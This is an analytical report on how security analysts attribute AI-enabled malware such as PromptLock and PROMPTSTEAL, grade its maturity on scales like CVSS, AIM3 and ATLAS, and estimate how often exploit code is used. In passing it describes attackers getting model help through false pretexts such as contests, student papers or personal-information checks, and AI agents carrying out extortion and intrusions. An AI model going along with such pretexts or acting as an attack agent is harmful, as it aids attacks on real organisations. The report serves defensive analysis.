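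Mandiant thought that Rostelecom-Solar or an associate might have built the program for such an exercise, or that somebody else might have reused the training code, with or without permission. The CyberWire quotes Mandiant as saying it lacked "sufficient evidence to determine the origin or purpose" of the malware. The comment in the code is good evidence of where some of the code came from, but it cannot show who last had the code or what they wanted to do with it.

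Dragos' *COSMICENERGY Malware Is Not an Immediate Threat to Industrial Control Systems* reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. Its analysts found errors and immature code, and thought the tool was probably made for a training exercise or for work on detecting attacks. According to SecurityWeek, they also noted that the code contained fixed addresses for a specific range of equipment. Those addresses would suit a training network whose layout the malware's developer already knew, but real sabotage can be just as specific. Homan and colleagues note that Stuxnet, the malware used against uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, also looked for one particular industrial process. The addresses would be strong evidence only if an investigator could match them to a training network or a real grid.

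IRONGATE's author is still unknown. The malware recorded five seconds of normal readings from an industrial controller and replayed them to the operator while sending the controller different instructions. It worked only with software that simulates a Siemens controller, and Siemens confirmed that the malware would fail against a standard real system. Parts of the code closely matched examples on an engineering blog. FireEye's team found no means of infection and concluded that IRONGATE was a test, a proof of concept or research.

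Most of the programs that installed IRONGATE refused to run if they detected an analyst's sandbox. Homan and colleagues thought this implied a malicious purpose, which did not fit well with their overall verdict. The verdict was sounder than that inference, because a researcher who wants a realistic demonstration may include the disguises that real attackers use. Bootkitty was certainly made by researchers, and they built it to hide from the operating system. Evasion fits crime and espionage somewhat better than research, but not by enough to outweigh a design that works only in a simulator.

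Dale Peterson (2016), who runs conferences on industrial security, expected a graduate student to come forward within a couple of weeks if IRONGATE was a student's project. Nobody seems to have done so publicly. This silence is some evidence against a project meant for publication, but a student might have abandoned the work or been embarrassed by the attention, and a company would never announce a private test.

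These cases are encouraging about analysts' judgement, but they are a biased test of it. We know who made Bootkitty and PromptLock because their makers wrote to ESET, which criminals and spies rarely do. In all four cases the analysts leaned towards research, testing or training, so a method that always gave that answer would have done equally well. A fair test would need some crude prototypes that were later traced to criminals, along with the verdicts analysts gave before anyone knew who had made them.

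### Why a stated purpose is weak evidence

A maker's explanation of an artifact may be false. After the China-linked group got Gemini's help by claiming to be in a hacking contest, Google's analysts saw it begin many later requests by mentioning the contest, including requests about phishing and web shells, which are scripts that give an intruder control of a hacked website. TEMP.Zagros, which had posed as a student, also said it was writing a paper or an "international article".

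Real students and contest players truthfully say the same things, so reading such a claim should hardly change an examiner's mind.

A false excuse does not prove hostility either. Raz and colleagues worded each of PromptLock's requests to look legitimate, and never showed the model the whole attack. When they wanted code to read sensitive files, they presented the task as a check for personal information. The larger of their two models refused so often that this step succeeded in only 10 to 40 percent of runs, depending on the type of machine. Someone who had only those requests and refusals would see a user inventing reasons to open other people's private files, and would probably guess, wrongly, that the user was a criminal.

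NYU's later explanation was convincing because other people could check it. The team members gave their names, the university confirmed the project and its funding to CyberScoop, and the paper described a design that closely resembled ESET's samples. The Bootkitty students named a real programme, which their published paper then acknowledged. A hostile group would find this evidence much harder to fake than a sentence typed into a chatbot.

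### What an AI company can see

An analyst examining a file usually has one version of a program, perhaps with a few prompts inside. The company that runs the model may have weeks of requests from the same account, in order, including which ones the model refused and what the user tried next. The company can compare what the user claims with what the user does afterwards.

A contest player who asks how to break into a practice machine has no obvious need for phishing emails or ways to get data out of an organisation. Google's analysts followed one suspected Chinese group as it asked about choosing targets, phishing, moving through a breached network, controlling hacked machines and removing data. The group also had access tokens for Amazon's cloud service and asked how to use them. Many of those questions could come from a student or a system administrator, but it is much harder to think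 of an innocent person who would ask all of them while holding such tokens.

Anthropic had an even fuller view of an extortion campaign that it disclosed in August 2025, the month PromptLock was discovered. According to CyberScoop, the attacker used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against at least 17 organisations. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* adds that the attacker stored preferred methods in a file of standing instructions, then had the model analyse stolen data to set the ransom. Some demands exceeded $500,000. The account's activity made its purpose clear, but an analyst who had recovered only one of the programs it produced might have needed a table of hypotheses to work that out.

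An AI company, too, may see only part of what a user does. The user can spread the work over several accounts or providers and keep the most revealing steps off the service. The provider may see a request for an attack without learning whether the attack took place. Raz and colleagues ran open-weight models on their own hardware, partly because commercial providers would have blocked their requests and might have closed their account. No AI company could therefore have supplied the missing context for PromptLock, and ESET had to work from the files.

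### PromptLock, clue by clue

The table applies Heuer's method to PromptLock. Each entry is a rough judgement of how likely the clue would be if that explanation were true. The uploader's country and the working attack functions don't help distinguish between the explanations, so they can be set aside.

The remaining clues in the files don't fit a product for sale well, because a seller would not leave the program tied to a local model or give it to antivirus companies before selling it. They also fit research, testing and student work better than crime. But none of them makes a criminal prototype unlikely, and they do little to distinguish a professor's project from a student's or a tester's. ESET could responsibly conclude little more from them than "a proof of concept or a work in progress". Only the last row, which relies on evidence from outside the files, identifies the academic project.

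| Clue | Academic demonstration | Security test | Student exercise | Product for sale | Criminal prototype | State prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploader in the United States | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Code for theft and encryption | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Several versions on a public scanning site | Likely | Possible | Likely | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely |
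| Bitcoin address linked to Satoshi Nakamoto | Likely | Likely | Likely | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Model expected at a local address | Likely | Possible | Likely | Unlikely | Possible | Possible |
| Destruction function apparently missing | Possible | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Possible | Possible |
| No known use in attacks | Likely | Likely | Likely | Possible | Possible | Possible |
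| Named university team claims it and publishes a matching design | Likely | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

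## Grading how mature it is

An analyst who knows that a university team made PromptLock still has to judge how close it came to hurting anyone. In the laboratory it could run most of a ransomware attack with nobody directing it, but it never had a victim. PROMPTSTEAL does far less, but a Russian state group used it against Ukraine. An analyst could call either program more mature, depending on whether "mature" means that the code works, that it needs little human help, or that somebody has used it on victims. The published scales differ mainly in which of these they measure.

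### Working code and real attacks

The oldest scales grade software flaws rather than malware. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by an international association of security teams called FIRST, scores how severe a flaw is. Its exploit maturity metric can lower the score if attackers don't seem to be exploiting the flaw. In version 4.0, published in 2023, this metric has three grades. A flaw is "Unreported" if nobody knows of public exploit code or attempted attacks. It is "Proof-of-Concept" if exploit code is public but there are no known attacks and no ready-made tools that simplify them. It is "Attacked" once somebody reports an attack, successful or not, or once such a tool exists.

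A software maker usually supplies the basic severity score, but the organisation that has to patch its computers chooses the exploit maturity grade, using whatever threat reports it has. If it leaves the grade blank, the formula uses "Attacked".

The previous version, 3.1, graded the quality of the code. "Unproven" meant that an exploit was only theoretical or that no code was available. "Proof-of-Concept" code worked in some situations and might need a skilled attacker to rework it. "Functional" code worked in most situations, and "High" meant that the code worked everywhere or that a worm was already spreading it. So an old grade of "Functional" is evidence of how well an exploit worked, but a newer grade of "Attacked" may be based on one failed attempt.

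The Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), developed by Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center, is a method for deciding how soon to fix a flaw. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has its own version, which leads to one of four decisions, from "Track" (keep watching) to "Act" (fix it as soon as possible). The exploitation field has three values. "None" means there is no public exploit and no evidence of attacks, "Public PoC" means an exploit or a well-known method is available, and "Active" requires reliable evidence that real attackers are using it. CISA's analysts publish this grade for many newly catalogued flaws, along with a separate yes-or-no field for whether an attacker could automate the early steps, from finding targets to breaking in. It makes sense to keep the two fields separate, because a flaw that is easy to attack automatically may never attract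 an attacker.

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, gives each technique in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, a maturity label. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a security test or demonstration on a realistic AI system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. MITRE's staff assign the labels from published research and reported cases. A single confirmed incident can make a technique "realized" even if the first sample to show it never worked, so the label doesn't predict what will happen to a particular file.

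Google Threat Intelligence Group's November 2025 report used a simpler label for individual malware families, either "Experimental" or "Observed in operations". It labeled the unfinished PROMPTFLUX "Experimental" and PROMPTSTEAL "Observed in operations". The second label does not imply that the malware relies heavily on AI. FRUITSHELL, a publicly available script that gives an intruder control of a computer, also received it, although its only AI feature is some text meant to get past security tools that use language models.

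### How much happens without a person

Two newer scales mostly measure autonomy, meaning here how many of an attacker's decisions a model makes. This differs from running unattended, which malware can do without AI. The WannaCry worm, which used no AI, spread around the world in 2017 with nobody steering it.

*AI Malware*, a report by Recorded Future, which sells cyber threat intelligence, proposes a five-level AI Malware Maturity Model (AIM3). At Level 1, "Experimenting", researchers or attackers build prototypes. At Level 2, "Adopting", attackers use AI for familiar tasks such as writing phishing emails and code. At Level 3, "Optimizing", AI becomes part of the attack itself, for example when malware gets commands from a model as it runs. At Level 4, "Transforming", AI systems plan several steps and use tools while a person stays involved. At Level 5, "Scaling", such systems manage whole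 campaigns with no human oversight. The company's analysts assign the levels themselves, largely from public reports.

The levels measure different things. Level 1 depends on what the makers were trying to do, Level 3 on where AI fits into the attack, and Level 5 on whether anybody is supervising. PromptLock's model writes code that runs on the target during the attack, which sounds like Level 3, but Recorded Future placed it at Level 1 because it came from an academic project. Recorded Future would presumably have graded the same file higher if a criminal gang had written it.

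The company did not treat all research and testing tools this way. It put HexStrike-AI and Villager, two penetration testing toolkits, at Level 3 because they call models and use agents. It even describes Villager as "AI-native", the term it uses to define Level 4 systems. It gave the malicious prompt in Amazon's coding assistant Level 2, higher than a prototype that mostly succeeded, although errors stopped the prompt from working.

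Recorded Future found no Level 5 cases and only one at Level 4, a Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Critics disputed even that case because people still had to step in for about 10 percent of the work.

In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group published a report titled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". Mancini (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company's analysts put the threat at Stage 5, meaning that AI models have carried out several phases of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Mancini does not define the lower stages. The grade describes attackers in general, and the analysts base it on mostly private evidence. According to CyberInsider, their September report drew on investigations of break-ins, tracking of known groups, and activity detected on Google's own platforms.

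The announcement also said that attackers were finding and exploiting newly patched flaws "all without human involvement", which seems to conflict with a stage that includes a human operator. Both descriptions could be accurate if a person set up the system and then left it to attack. But Google's Stage 5 is not equivalent to Recorded Future's Level 5, which rules out human oversight. A system that barely met Google's definition might reach only Level 4 on Recorded Future's scale, so somebody who compared the numbers without reading the definitions would overestimate its maturity.

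Loose descriptions of autonomy cause similar trouble. Google's September report described attackers as "creating highly autonomous systems", in a passage quoted by Gizmodo. Yet eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* says that Google had not then seen an attack that was fully autonomous from start to finish. By November, Google was reporting that the AI system from the exposed server had attacked newly patched flaws. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) treats these attacks as the first fully autonomous ones.

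### Whether anyone came to harm

The OECD's online monitor of AI news distinguishes incidents, in which an AI system has led to harm, from hazards, in which one plausibly could. Its entry *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* classifies the prototype, PromptLock, as a hazard because it had harmed nobody.

Software writes these labels and the reasons for them, and the monitor carries a warning that its content should not be treated as the organisation's official view. The software worked only from news articles, and it labelled two of those listed under the PromptLock entry as an "incident". One was a general piece about ransomware attacks that had done real damage. The other announced the first AI-powered ransomware, and the software's stated reason for the label was that the program "directly causes harm through cybercrime". That was wrong about PromptLock, though the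 headline makes the mistake understandable.

A scale that requires harm is stricter than one that requires only use. The attacker who tampered with Amazon's assistant tried to damage real users' systems. That would count as an attack on a scale that includes attempts, but only as a hazard on one that requires harm, if no user lost anything.

### PromptLock, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL compared

The table applies every scale to the three programs. An asterisk marks a grade that the scale's owner published. The other grades stretch the scales' definitions somewhat. CVSS and SSVC are for software flaws, which none of these programs depends on, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems rather than attacks that use them. The ATLAS row shows the label each technique would get if the sample were the only evidence.

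| Scale | Mainly measures | PromptLock | PROMPTFLUX | PROMPTSTEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 3.1, exploit code maturity | Whether the code works | Proof-of-Concept | Proof-of-Concept at most | Functional |
| CVSS 4.0, exploit maturity | Use | Proof-of-Concept | Proof-of-Concept at most | Attacked |
| SSVC, exploitation | Use | Public PoC | Public PoC at most | Active |
| MITRE ATLAS, technique maturity | Use | Feasible or demonstrated | Feasible at most | Realized |
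| Google's status label | Use | Experimental* | Experimental* | Observed in operations* |
| Recorded Future's AIM3 | Autonomy, mixed with purpose | Level 1* | Level 1* | Level 3* |
| Google's stages | Autonomy in real attacks | Below Stage 5 | Below Stage 5 | Probably below Stage 5 |
| OECD monitor | Harm | Hazard* | Hazard | Incident, if the theft succeeded |

Some of these entries are debatable. The NYU team published a design for PromptLock but not a working copy, so a strict grader might refuse it the "Proof-of-Concept" rating, which requires public code under CVSS 4.0. Stage 5 seems too high for PROMPTSTEAL, which uses a model to survey a computer and collect documents but not to make decisions about either step. A very literal reader could still count those steps as several stages of an attack.

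PROMPTSTEAL comes first or ties for first in every row, even though its model only supplies commands that the attacker could have written in advance. PromptLock is the most autonomous of the three because its model has to examine the files it finds and write code for several parts of the attack. It doesn't come first in any row because Google's stages cover only real attacks and Recorded Future marked it down for being research. The order reverses only if an analyst considers autonomy separately.

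A single maturity score would hide this disagreement. Suppose an analyst scores each program from 0 to 2 on working code, autonomy and use. On those three measures, PromptLock might score 1, 2 and 0, and PROMPTSTEAL 2, 1 and 2. With equal weights, PROMPTSTEAL totals 5 points and PromptLock 3. If the weights for working code and use stay at 1, PromptLock scores higher only when the weight for autonomy is above 3. PROMPTFLUX, at perhaps 0, 1 and 0, never scores higher than either program under any weights, so an analyst can call it the least mature without first deciding which measure matters most.

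### Does autonomy make an attack more dangerous?

Much of the alarm about AI malware assumes that more autonomous programs are more dangerous. This is partly right, because an attacker's time is limited and a system that makes its own decisions lets one person attack many more organisations. CyberInsider describes a criminal who set up AI agents in a victim's cloud account to scan for weaknesses and collect passwords. The agents fixed their own errors and changed addresses while running. The attacker built and launched the operation in under six hours, and it captured thousands of other organisations' credentials. Google's analysts thought the speed and independence mattered more than the methods, which were not new.

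John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said much the same about the November attacks. He thinks attackers mostly pursue known, unfixed flaws with "much greater speed and scale" (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). If he is right, grading maturity only by new techniques would miss the main change.

The best data come from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru and colleagues gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100 and listed the attack techniques the user had sought the model's help with. The group behind the Chinese espionage campaign scored 100. It had used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but dozens of medium-risk users had used about as many and several low-risk users had used more. Guru and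 colleagues attribute the difference in risk to the software the group built around the model, which let it carry an attack from one stage to the next.

Across all the accounts, risk correlated only weakly with the number of techniques (0.27, where 1 would be a perfect correlation) and with technical skill (0.28, after the researchers removed skill from the risk score). A defender who judged attackers by how accomplished they seemed would often misjudge which ones posed the most risk.

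This is good evidence against ranking attackers by skill, but weaker evidence for ranking them by autonomy. The argument about orchestration rests heavily on one group. The score also includes how much the model contributed to the harm, so users who give the model more to do will tend to score higher by definition. And merely having an agent did not make users more dangerous, since the 80 percent who had the Claude Code agent had much the same risk profiles as those who used only the ordinary chat service.

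The clearest marker of high risk was lateral movement, or spreading from one machine to others inside a victim's network. The 54 users who sought help with it had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all users. Someone who needs this help has usually broken in already, so the finding supports giving operational use at least as much attention as autonomy. The share of users at medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first half of the study to 56 percent in the second, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase.

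Autonomy is hard to measure, too. Anthropic's disclosure of the espionage campaign put AI's share of the work at 80 to 90 percent. SmartBrief's *The agentic shift* cites an objection from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, that counting the requests an AI generates is misleading. In a hypothetical operation, an agent makes 980 requests to scan machines, and a person makes 20 decisions about whom to attack and what to steal. The operation is 98 percent autonomous by count, even though it cannot proceed without the person's decisions.

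CyberInsider also reports that a China-linked espionage group tried to design an agent that would observe a target, reason about it and choose what to do, but got no further than trying to build it. The planned agent was more advanced than PROMPTSTEAL, which had already reached its targets.

Autonomy seems to multiply the harm from an attack that somebody is willing to launch and that works at least occasionally. Suppose a criminal can attack 10 organisations by hand and succeeds against 20 percent of them, for an average of two victims. An agent that succeeds only 2 percent of the time but attacks 500 organisations will average ten victims, five times as many. This is why the noisy, clumsy frameworks that Otto describes deserve attention. Autonomy added no harm in PromptLock's case, because nobody launched it.

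### Choosing a scale, and who publishes it

Either SSVC or the current version of CVSS suits an organisation deciding which flaws to patch first, since both take account of real attacks. Neither helps against PROMPTSTEAL, which arrived as an email attachment, so there was no flaw to patch. For a defender deciding whether to search its computers for a particular program, Google's "Observed in operations" label is more useful than any rating of the program's sophistication. The defender still needs to check whom the attackers targeted, because a program used against Ukrainian officials may pose little immediate risk to a small American business.

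Someone planning defences for the next two years has more reason to use ATLAS or AIM3. Over that period, the technique matters more than the sample, and PromptLock deserves more weight than its Level 1 grade suggests. The split between incidents and hazards suits governments that want to count harm separately from warnings, provided a person checks the automatic labels before using the totals.

AI companies need a different score because they can act before there is a victim. Guru and colleagues add up three parts: the threat the user poses, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply their parts. If a user scores 8 out of 10 for threat, 7 for the model's contribution and 0 for impact, multiplying gives zero and the account would not be reviewed. Adding gives 15 out of 30, which is enough to justify a closer look. Guru and colleagues acknowledge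 that the total does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

Several of these scales come from companies that sell protection against the threats they grade. Recorded Future ends its analysis by promoting its malware intelligence service and a video about tracking PROMPTSTEAL with it. Google released its Stage 5 warning with Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which promotes its Google AI Threat Defense product. This commercial interest does not always lead to exaggeration. Recorded Future mainly argued that most AI malware was less advanced than the headlines implied, and a reputation for calm judgement can also attract customers.

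Companies have more latitude in choosing what to measure than in assigning grades. Recorded Future counted four announcements of a "first-ever" kind of AI malware or attack between July and November 2025, covering MalTerminal, PROMPTSTEAL, PromptLock and Anthropic's espionage case. All four claims could be true, because one program can be the earliest known example, another the first that a state used, and another the first ransomware.

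Outsiders can check some grades much better than others. Ukraine's computer emergency response team also reported PROMPTSTEAL, so its "Observed in operations" label does not depend on Google alone. Anthropic published less about the espionage campaign than some defenders wanted. British security researcher Kevin Beaumont, quoted in SmartBrief, complained that its techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, replied that the company was sharing the details privately. For Stage 5, Matthews notes that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system on the exposed server had successfully attacked, so readers cannot judge how much harm it did.

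## Counting how often attack code is used against real victims

An examiner judging a new artifact wants to know what share of similar programs ever receive a label such as "Observed in operations". This share is a base rate, and it depends on the reference class, the set of past cases that the examiner treats as comparable. Nobody has tracked a large collection of AI malware for years to see what became of it. Researchers have done this for software flaws, so flaws are the best-measured reference class available.

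The comparison is inexact because a flaw counts as exploited if anybody attacks it with any code. The figures are therefore closer to measuring whether a technique gets used than whether one sample does. A particular exploit file is less likely to be used than the flaw it targets is to be attacked, because attackers can write their own code.

### How many flaws attackers exploit

Publicly known flaws receive a number in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list. FIRST's Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates each day how likely attackers are to exploit each listed flaw in the next 30 days. Its developers train it on reports from firewalls, intrusion detectors and honeypots (decoy computers meant to be attacked).

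*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) matched six and a half years of these reports with the 192,035 flaws published by the end of 2022. The sensors had recorded attacks on 12,243 of them, or 6.4 percent. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* (2024) extended the count to May 2024 and found attacks on 13,807 of 237,687 flaws, or 5.8 percent.

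The rates for recent flaws are much lower. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, followed flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026 until late October 2026. The groups of companies in that study add up to about 103,000 flaws, and attackers had exploited about 1.6 percent of them. By the end of 2025, VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks exploits, had confirmed attacks on just 1 percent of the flaws listed for that year.

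Part of the difference arises because old flaws have had years to attract an attacker. The Cyentia Institute warned that the apparent decline for newer flaws may only be a delay. The definitions also differ. EPSS counts any recorded attempt, even a failed one against a machine without the flaw, while the recent studies rely on catalogues of reported exploitation. Empirical Security (2026), which released the newest version of EPSS, says attackers eventually exploit about 1 in 40 flaws. But it also gives 0.025, the same proportion, as the score for random guessing. On the measure Jacobs and colleagues used for an earlier version, that score equals the share of flaws attacked during the test period, so 1 in 40 may be a monthly figure.

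The remaining reason is that people are publishing far more flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) compares newly exploited flaws with newly published ones. The ratio peaked at 2.7 percent in the second half of 2023 and was 1.4 percent in the first half of 2026. It fell in that half-year even though attackers exploited more flaws, because the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10 percent while the number of published flaws rose by 45 percent.

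AI has contributed to this growth by making flaws easier to find. Garrity identified 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, which is close to the rate for all flaws.

AI makes crude malware easier to write, so the share of samples used in attacks can fall even as the number used rises. Suppose attackers use 12 of 400 AI-linked samples in one year and 24 of 2,400 the next. The base rate falls from 3 percent to 1 percent, but the number of samples used against victims doubles. Anyone reporting a falling rate should also report the number of samples used.

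Exploited flaws vary widely in how many organisations they reach. According to the Cyentia Institute, half never show up in more than 1 in 5,000 organisations, and fewer than 5 percent reach more than 1 in 10.

### Why public code is a weak sign of attacks

More flaws have public exploit code than are used in attacks, and the table compares the two shares. The shares in Mosk's row come from adding up that study's groups. For 2025, *Introducing the 2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report* (Condon, 2026) counted exploits for more than 10,000 flaws, probably between a fifth and a quarter of the year's total.

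| Flaws counted | Exploited | With public exploit code |
|---|---|---|
| Published by the end of 2022 (Jacobs and colleagues) | 6.4% | 12.6% |
| Published January 2024 to March 2026 (Mosk) | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| Listed for 2025 (Condon) | 1% | Roughly 20–25% |

The last column varies so much mainly because the researchers disagree about what counts as exploit code. Condon says much of the recent AI-generated code is fake or doesn't work, yet it still adds to the total.

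The share of flaws with public attack code that attackers exploit, P(exploited | public code), is easy to confuse with the share of exploited flaws that have public attack code, P(public code | exploited).

Metasploit is a popular toolkit of ready-to-run exploits for penetration testers. Jacobs and colleagues found that attackers went after 60.5 percent of the flaws with a Metasploit module during December 2022, but only 14.9 percent of the nearly 8,000 flaws attacked that month had a module. The percentages differ because the same overlap of about 1,150 flaws is divided by about 1,900 flaws with a module in the first case and by nearly 8,000 attacked flaws in the second.

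For public attack code of all kinds, the better-measured figure is the share of exploited flaws that have it. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) found a public exploit for 36.4 percent of 3,758 exploited flaws in open records kept by Luxembourg's incident response centre. *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013) found that 393 of 1,277 exploited flaws, or 31 percent, appeared in a large public archive of exploits.

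Bayes' rule turns this into the answer an examiner usually wants:

P(exploited | public code) = P(public code | exploited) × P(exploited) / P(public code)

With Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's 36.4 percent and Mosk's two shares, this gives 0.364 × 0.016 / 0.045, or about 13 percent. The estimate is rough because the two studies cover different flaws. It also includes flaws that attackers exploited before anyone published code, so the share exploited afterwards must be lower.

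The figures for 2025 suggest a much lower rate. Condon's numbers imply that attackers had exploited about 420 of that year's flaws by December. Even if all of them had public code, they would be only about 4 percent of the flaws with code. Attackers will exploit some of the others later, and the fake exploits make the rate lower than it would be for working code alone.

The 2013 study also looked at exploit kits, websites that criminals set up to attack visitors' browsers automatically. If a flaw was in a kit sold on the black market, there was about a 76 percent chance that attackers were using it. Code packaged for criminals, or code that anyone can run straight away, is therefore much stronger evidence of coming attacks than a demonstration on a code-sharing site. An examiner could reasonably make the same distinction between an AI malware kit with paying customers and a conference demonstration.

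### Whether publishing code causes attacks

A flaw that is easy to exploit in a widely used product will attract both researchers and criminals, who may write code for it independently. Sometimes researchers publish an exploit because they have heard about an attack. Garrity (2026) found in *State of Exploitation 2026* that about 29 percent of the flaws newly known to be exploited in 2025 were exploited on or before the day of their CVE listing. Code published after that day cannot have caused the first attacks on those flaws.

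The sensors may also make the connection look stronger than it is. Jacobs and colleagues note that most sensors recognise only attacks that have a signature, a written description of what the attack looks like. A published exploit makes a signature easier to write, so sensors are probably more likely to detect attacks that use public code than attacks that use private code.

Some attackers don't need public exploit code. Condon reports that a third of the 2025 flaws known to have been used in ransomware attacks still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that Mandiant analyzed 138 flaws disclosed in 2023 and found no consistent correlation between the release of an exploit and the timing of attacks.

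The best test comes from a sudden increase in published flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a group of large US technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws. Mosk compared these firms with 26 other large firms outside China. The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by at least two thirds, and the number of their flaws with public exploit code rose about as much. But the number of their flaws that attackers exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month.

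If a shortage of public code had been holding attackers back, that number should have gone up. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws they expect to bring the best return. The numbers are small, though, so the study can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate increase. It also cannot rule out that a published exploit helps a particular criminal attack a particular victim.

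Recording errors can make exploit code and attacks look even more closely linked. When Bonhomme and Dulaunoy first ran their analysis, 40 percent of their exploitation dates were wrong because a data-collection program had recorded each new entry in a public exploit archive as an attack. After they corrected this, the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure fell from 458 to 86. Counting every AI-linked upload to VirusTotal as an attack would be the same mistake.

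EPSS does better than any single clue because it combines public code with more than a thousand other features of a flaw. At one cutoff, the 2023 version flagged 67.8 percent of the flaws that attackers exploited in the following month, and 78.5 percent of the flaws it flagged were exploited in that month. A comparable system for AI malware would need thousands of samples with known outcomes, which nobody has.

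### How quickly attackers exploit new flaws

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigating break-ins during 2025, reports that the average time to exploit a flaw has fallen sharply. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) puts the average at 63 days in 2018, minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven days in 2025. A negative number means that attacks began before a patch was available. Breaker Rolfe's *Google Mandiant* (2024) reports that the average dropped from 32 days to five in 2023.

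The average can be minus seven days even if attackers rarely strike a week before the patch. For example, if they exploit seven flaws 30 days before a patch and three flaws 50 days after it, the average is minus six days, though no attack happened near that date. The average would also fall if zero-day attacks became more common, even if attackers exploited patched flaws no faster than before. Zero-days made up 97 of the 138 flaws in Mandiant's 2023 analysis, so they have a large effect on the result.

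Garrity instead measures the time from the day a flaw enters the CVE list to the earliest evidence of exploitation. The median time fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The share exploited on or before the day of listing rose from 23.6 percent in 2024 to about 29 percent in 2025, then fell to 23.4 percent.

The drop to 80 days may partly reflect the surge in new flaws, which makes the exploited ones younger on average. Better detection could also have contributed, since VulnCheck added new sources and its own decoy machines during 2025. Garrity also counted the flaws attacked within 31 days of publication and found about 200 in the first half of 2026, close to the comparable figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. So early attacks have not become much more common, even though the median has fallen by a third.

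*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reproduces a far more dramatic chart, the Zero Day Clock, in which the average time to exploit falls from 2.3 years for flaws published in 2018 to about three hours for those published in 2026. But the chart measures the time until somebody publishes an exploit, rather than the time until somebody attacks. Its data are also from 1 July 2026, so it could include a 2018 flaw that took eight years to exploit, but no 2026 flaw that took more than six months. Missing those slower cases would make the average fall even if exploits were not appearing any faster. Garrity's count avoids this problem by giving every flaw the same 31 days, provided those days have passed before the count is made.

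Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a median of 298 days from disclosure to evidence of exploitation, excluding flaws that attackers exploited before disclosure. Most of their exploitation dates are when a catalogue listed the flaw as exploited, so the attacks may have started much earlier. The security company Rapid7 reports that the median time from disclosure to a listing in the US government's catalogue fell from 8.5 days to 5.0.

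Attackers are probably getting faster, and AI systems that turn patches into exploits could speed them up further, but the evidence that they now need only a few hours is weak. Half of the newly exploited flaws in Garrity's latest count took longer than 80 days to show any sign of attack, so a few months without observed attacks after a new technique appears are not good evidence that attackers will ignore it.

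### Unit 42's 405 samples

In Unit 42's August 2026 study, 12 of 405 AI-linked files (3.0 percent) had appeared on customers' computers, which is the closest thing to a base rate for AI malware. The analysts collected the files from the company's own sandbox reports, VirusTotal and published research. They included any file in which AI was part of the malware, its delivery or merely its branding. They searched the company's records for each file's hash, a fingerprint calculated from the file's exact contents.

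The analysts left out accounts that customers used for testing. They also searched files that customers' computers and firewalls sent to the company's sandbox between June 2024 and June 2025, and found roughly 15 to 20 of the 405 among them.

Demonstration code was the largest group among the other 97 percent. Many of these programs contacted only local or private addresses, logged every step and came from a single upload by a university or security research group. Some were in folders with names like "research" or "analysis". Companies testing their own defences uploaded the same file several times in a short period, often during business hours. The rest only used AI branding, though Unit 42 acknowledges that these files are a real threat to people who download them.

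The script that Huntress recovered from a real break-in printed its progress, so Unit 42 is too confident when it says that no working attacker would leave such detailed logging switched on.

The twelve files seen on customers' computers came from five families. Unit 42 reports seven versions of FunkSec in its text but lists hashes for eight, and the total is twelve only if there are eight.

| Family | Files | AI's part, according to Unit 42 |
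|---|---|---|
| FunkSec, ransomware | 8 | A model probably wrote some of the code |
| Recipe Lister, a fake recipe app with a backdoor | 1 | AI branding |
| Oyster, a backdoor in a fake Dropbox installer | 1 | Attackers use AI to write this kind of delivery code |
| Rhadamanthys, an information stealer | 1 | Part of an "AI-enabled infection chain" |
| A file posing as part of an antivirus product | 1 | Arrived alongside AI-branded lures |

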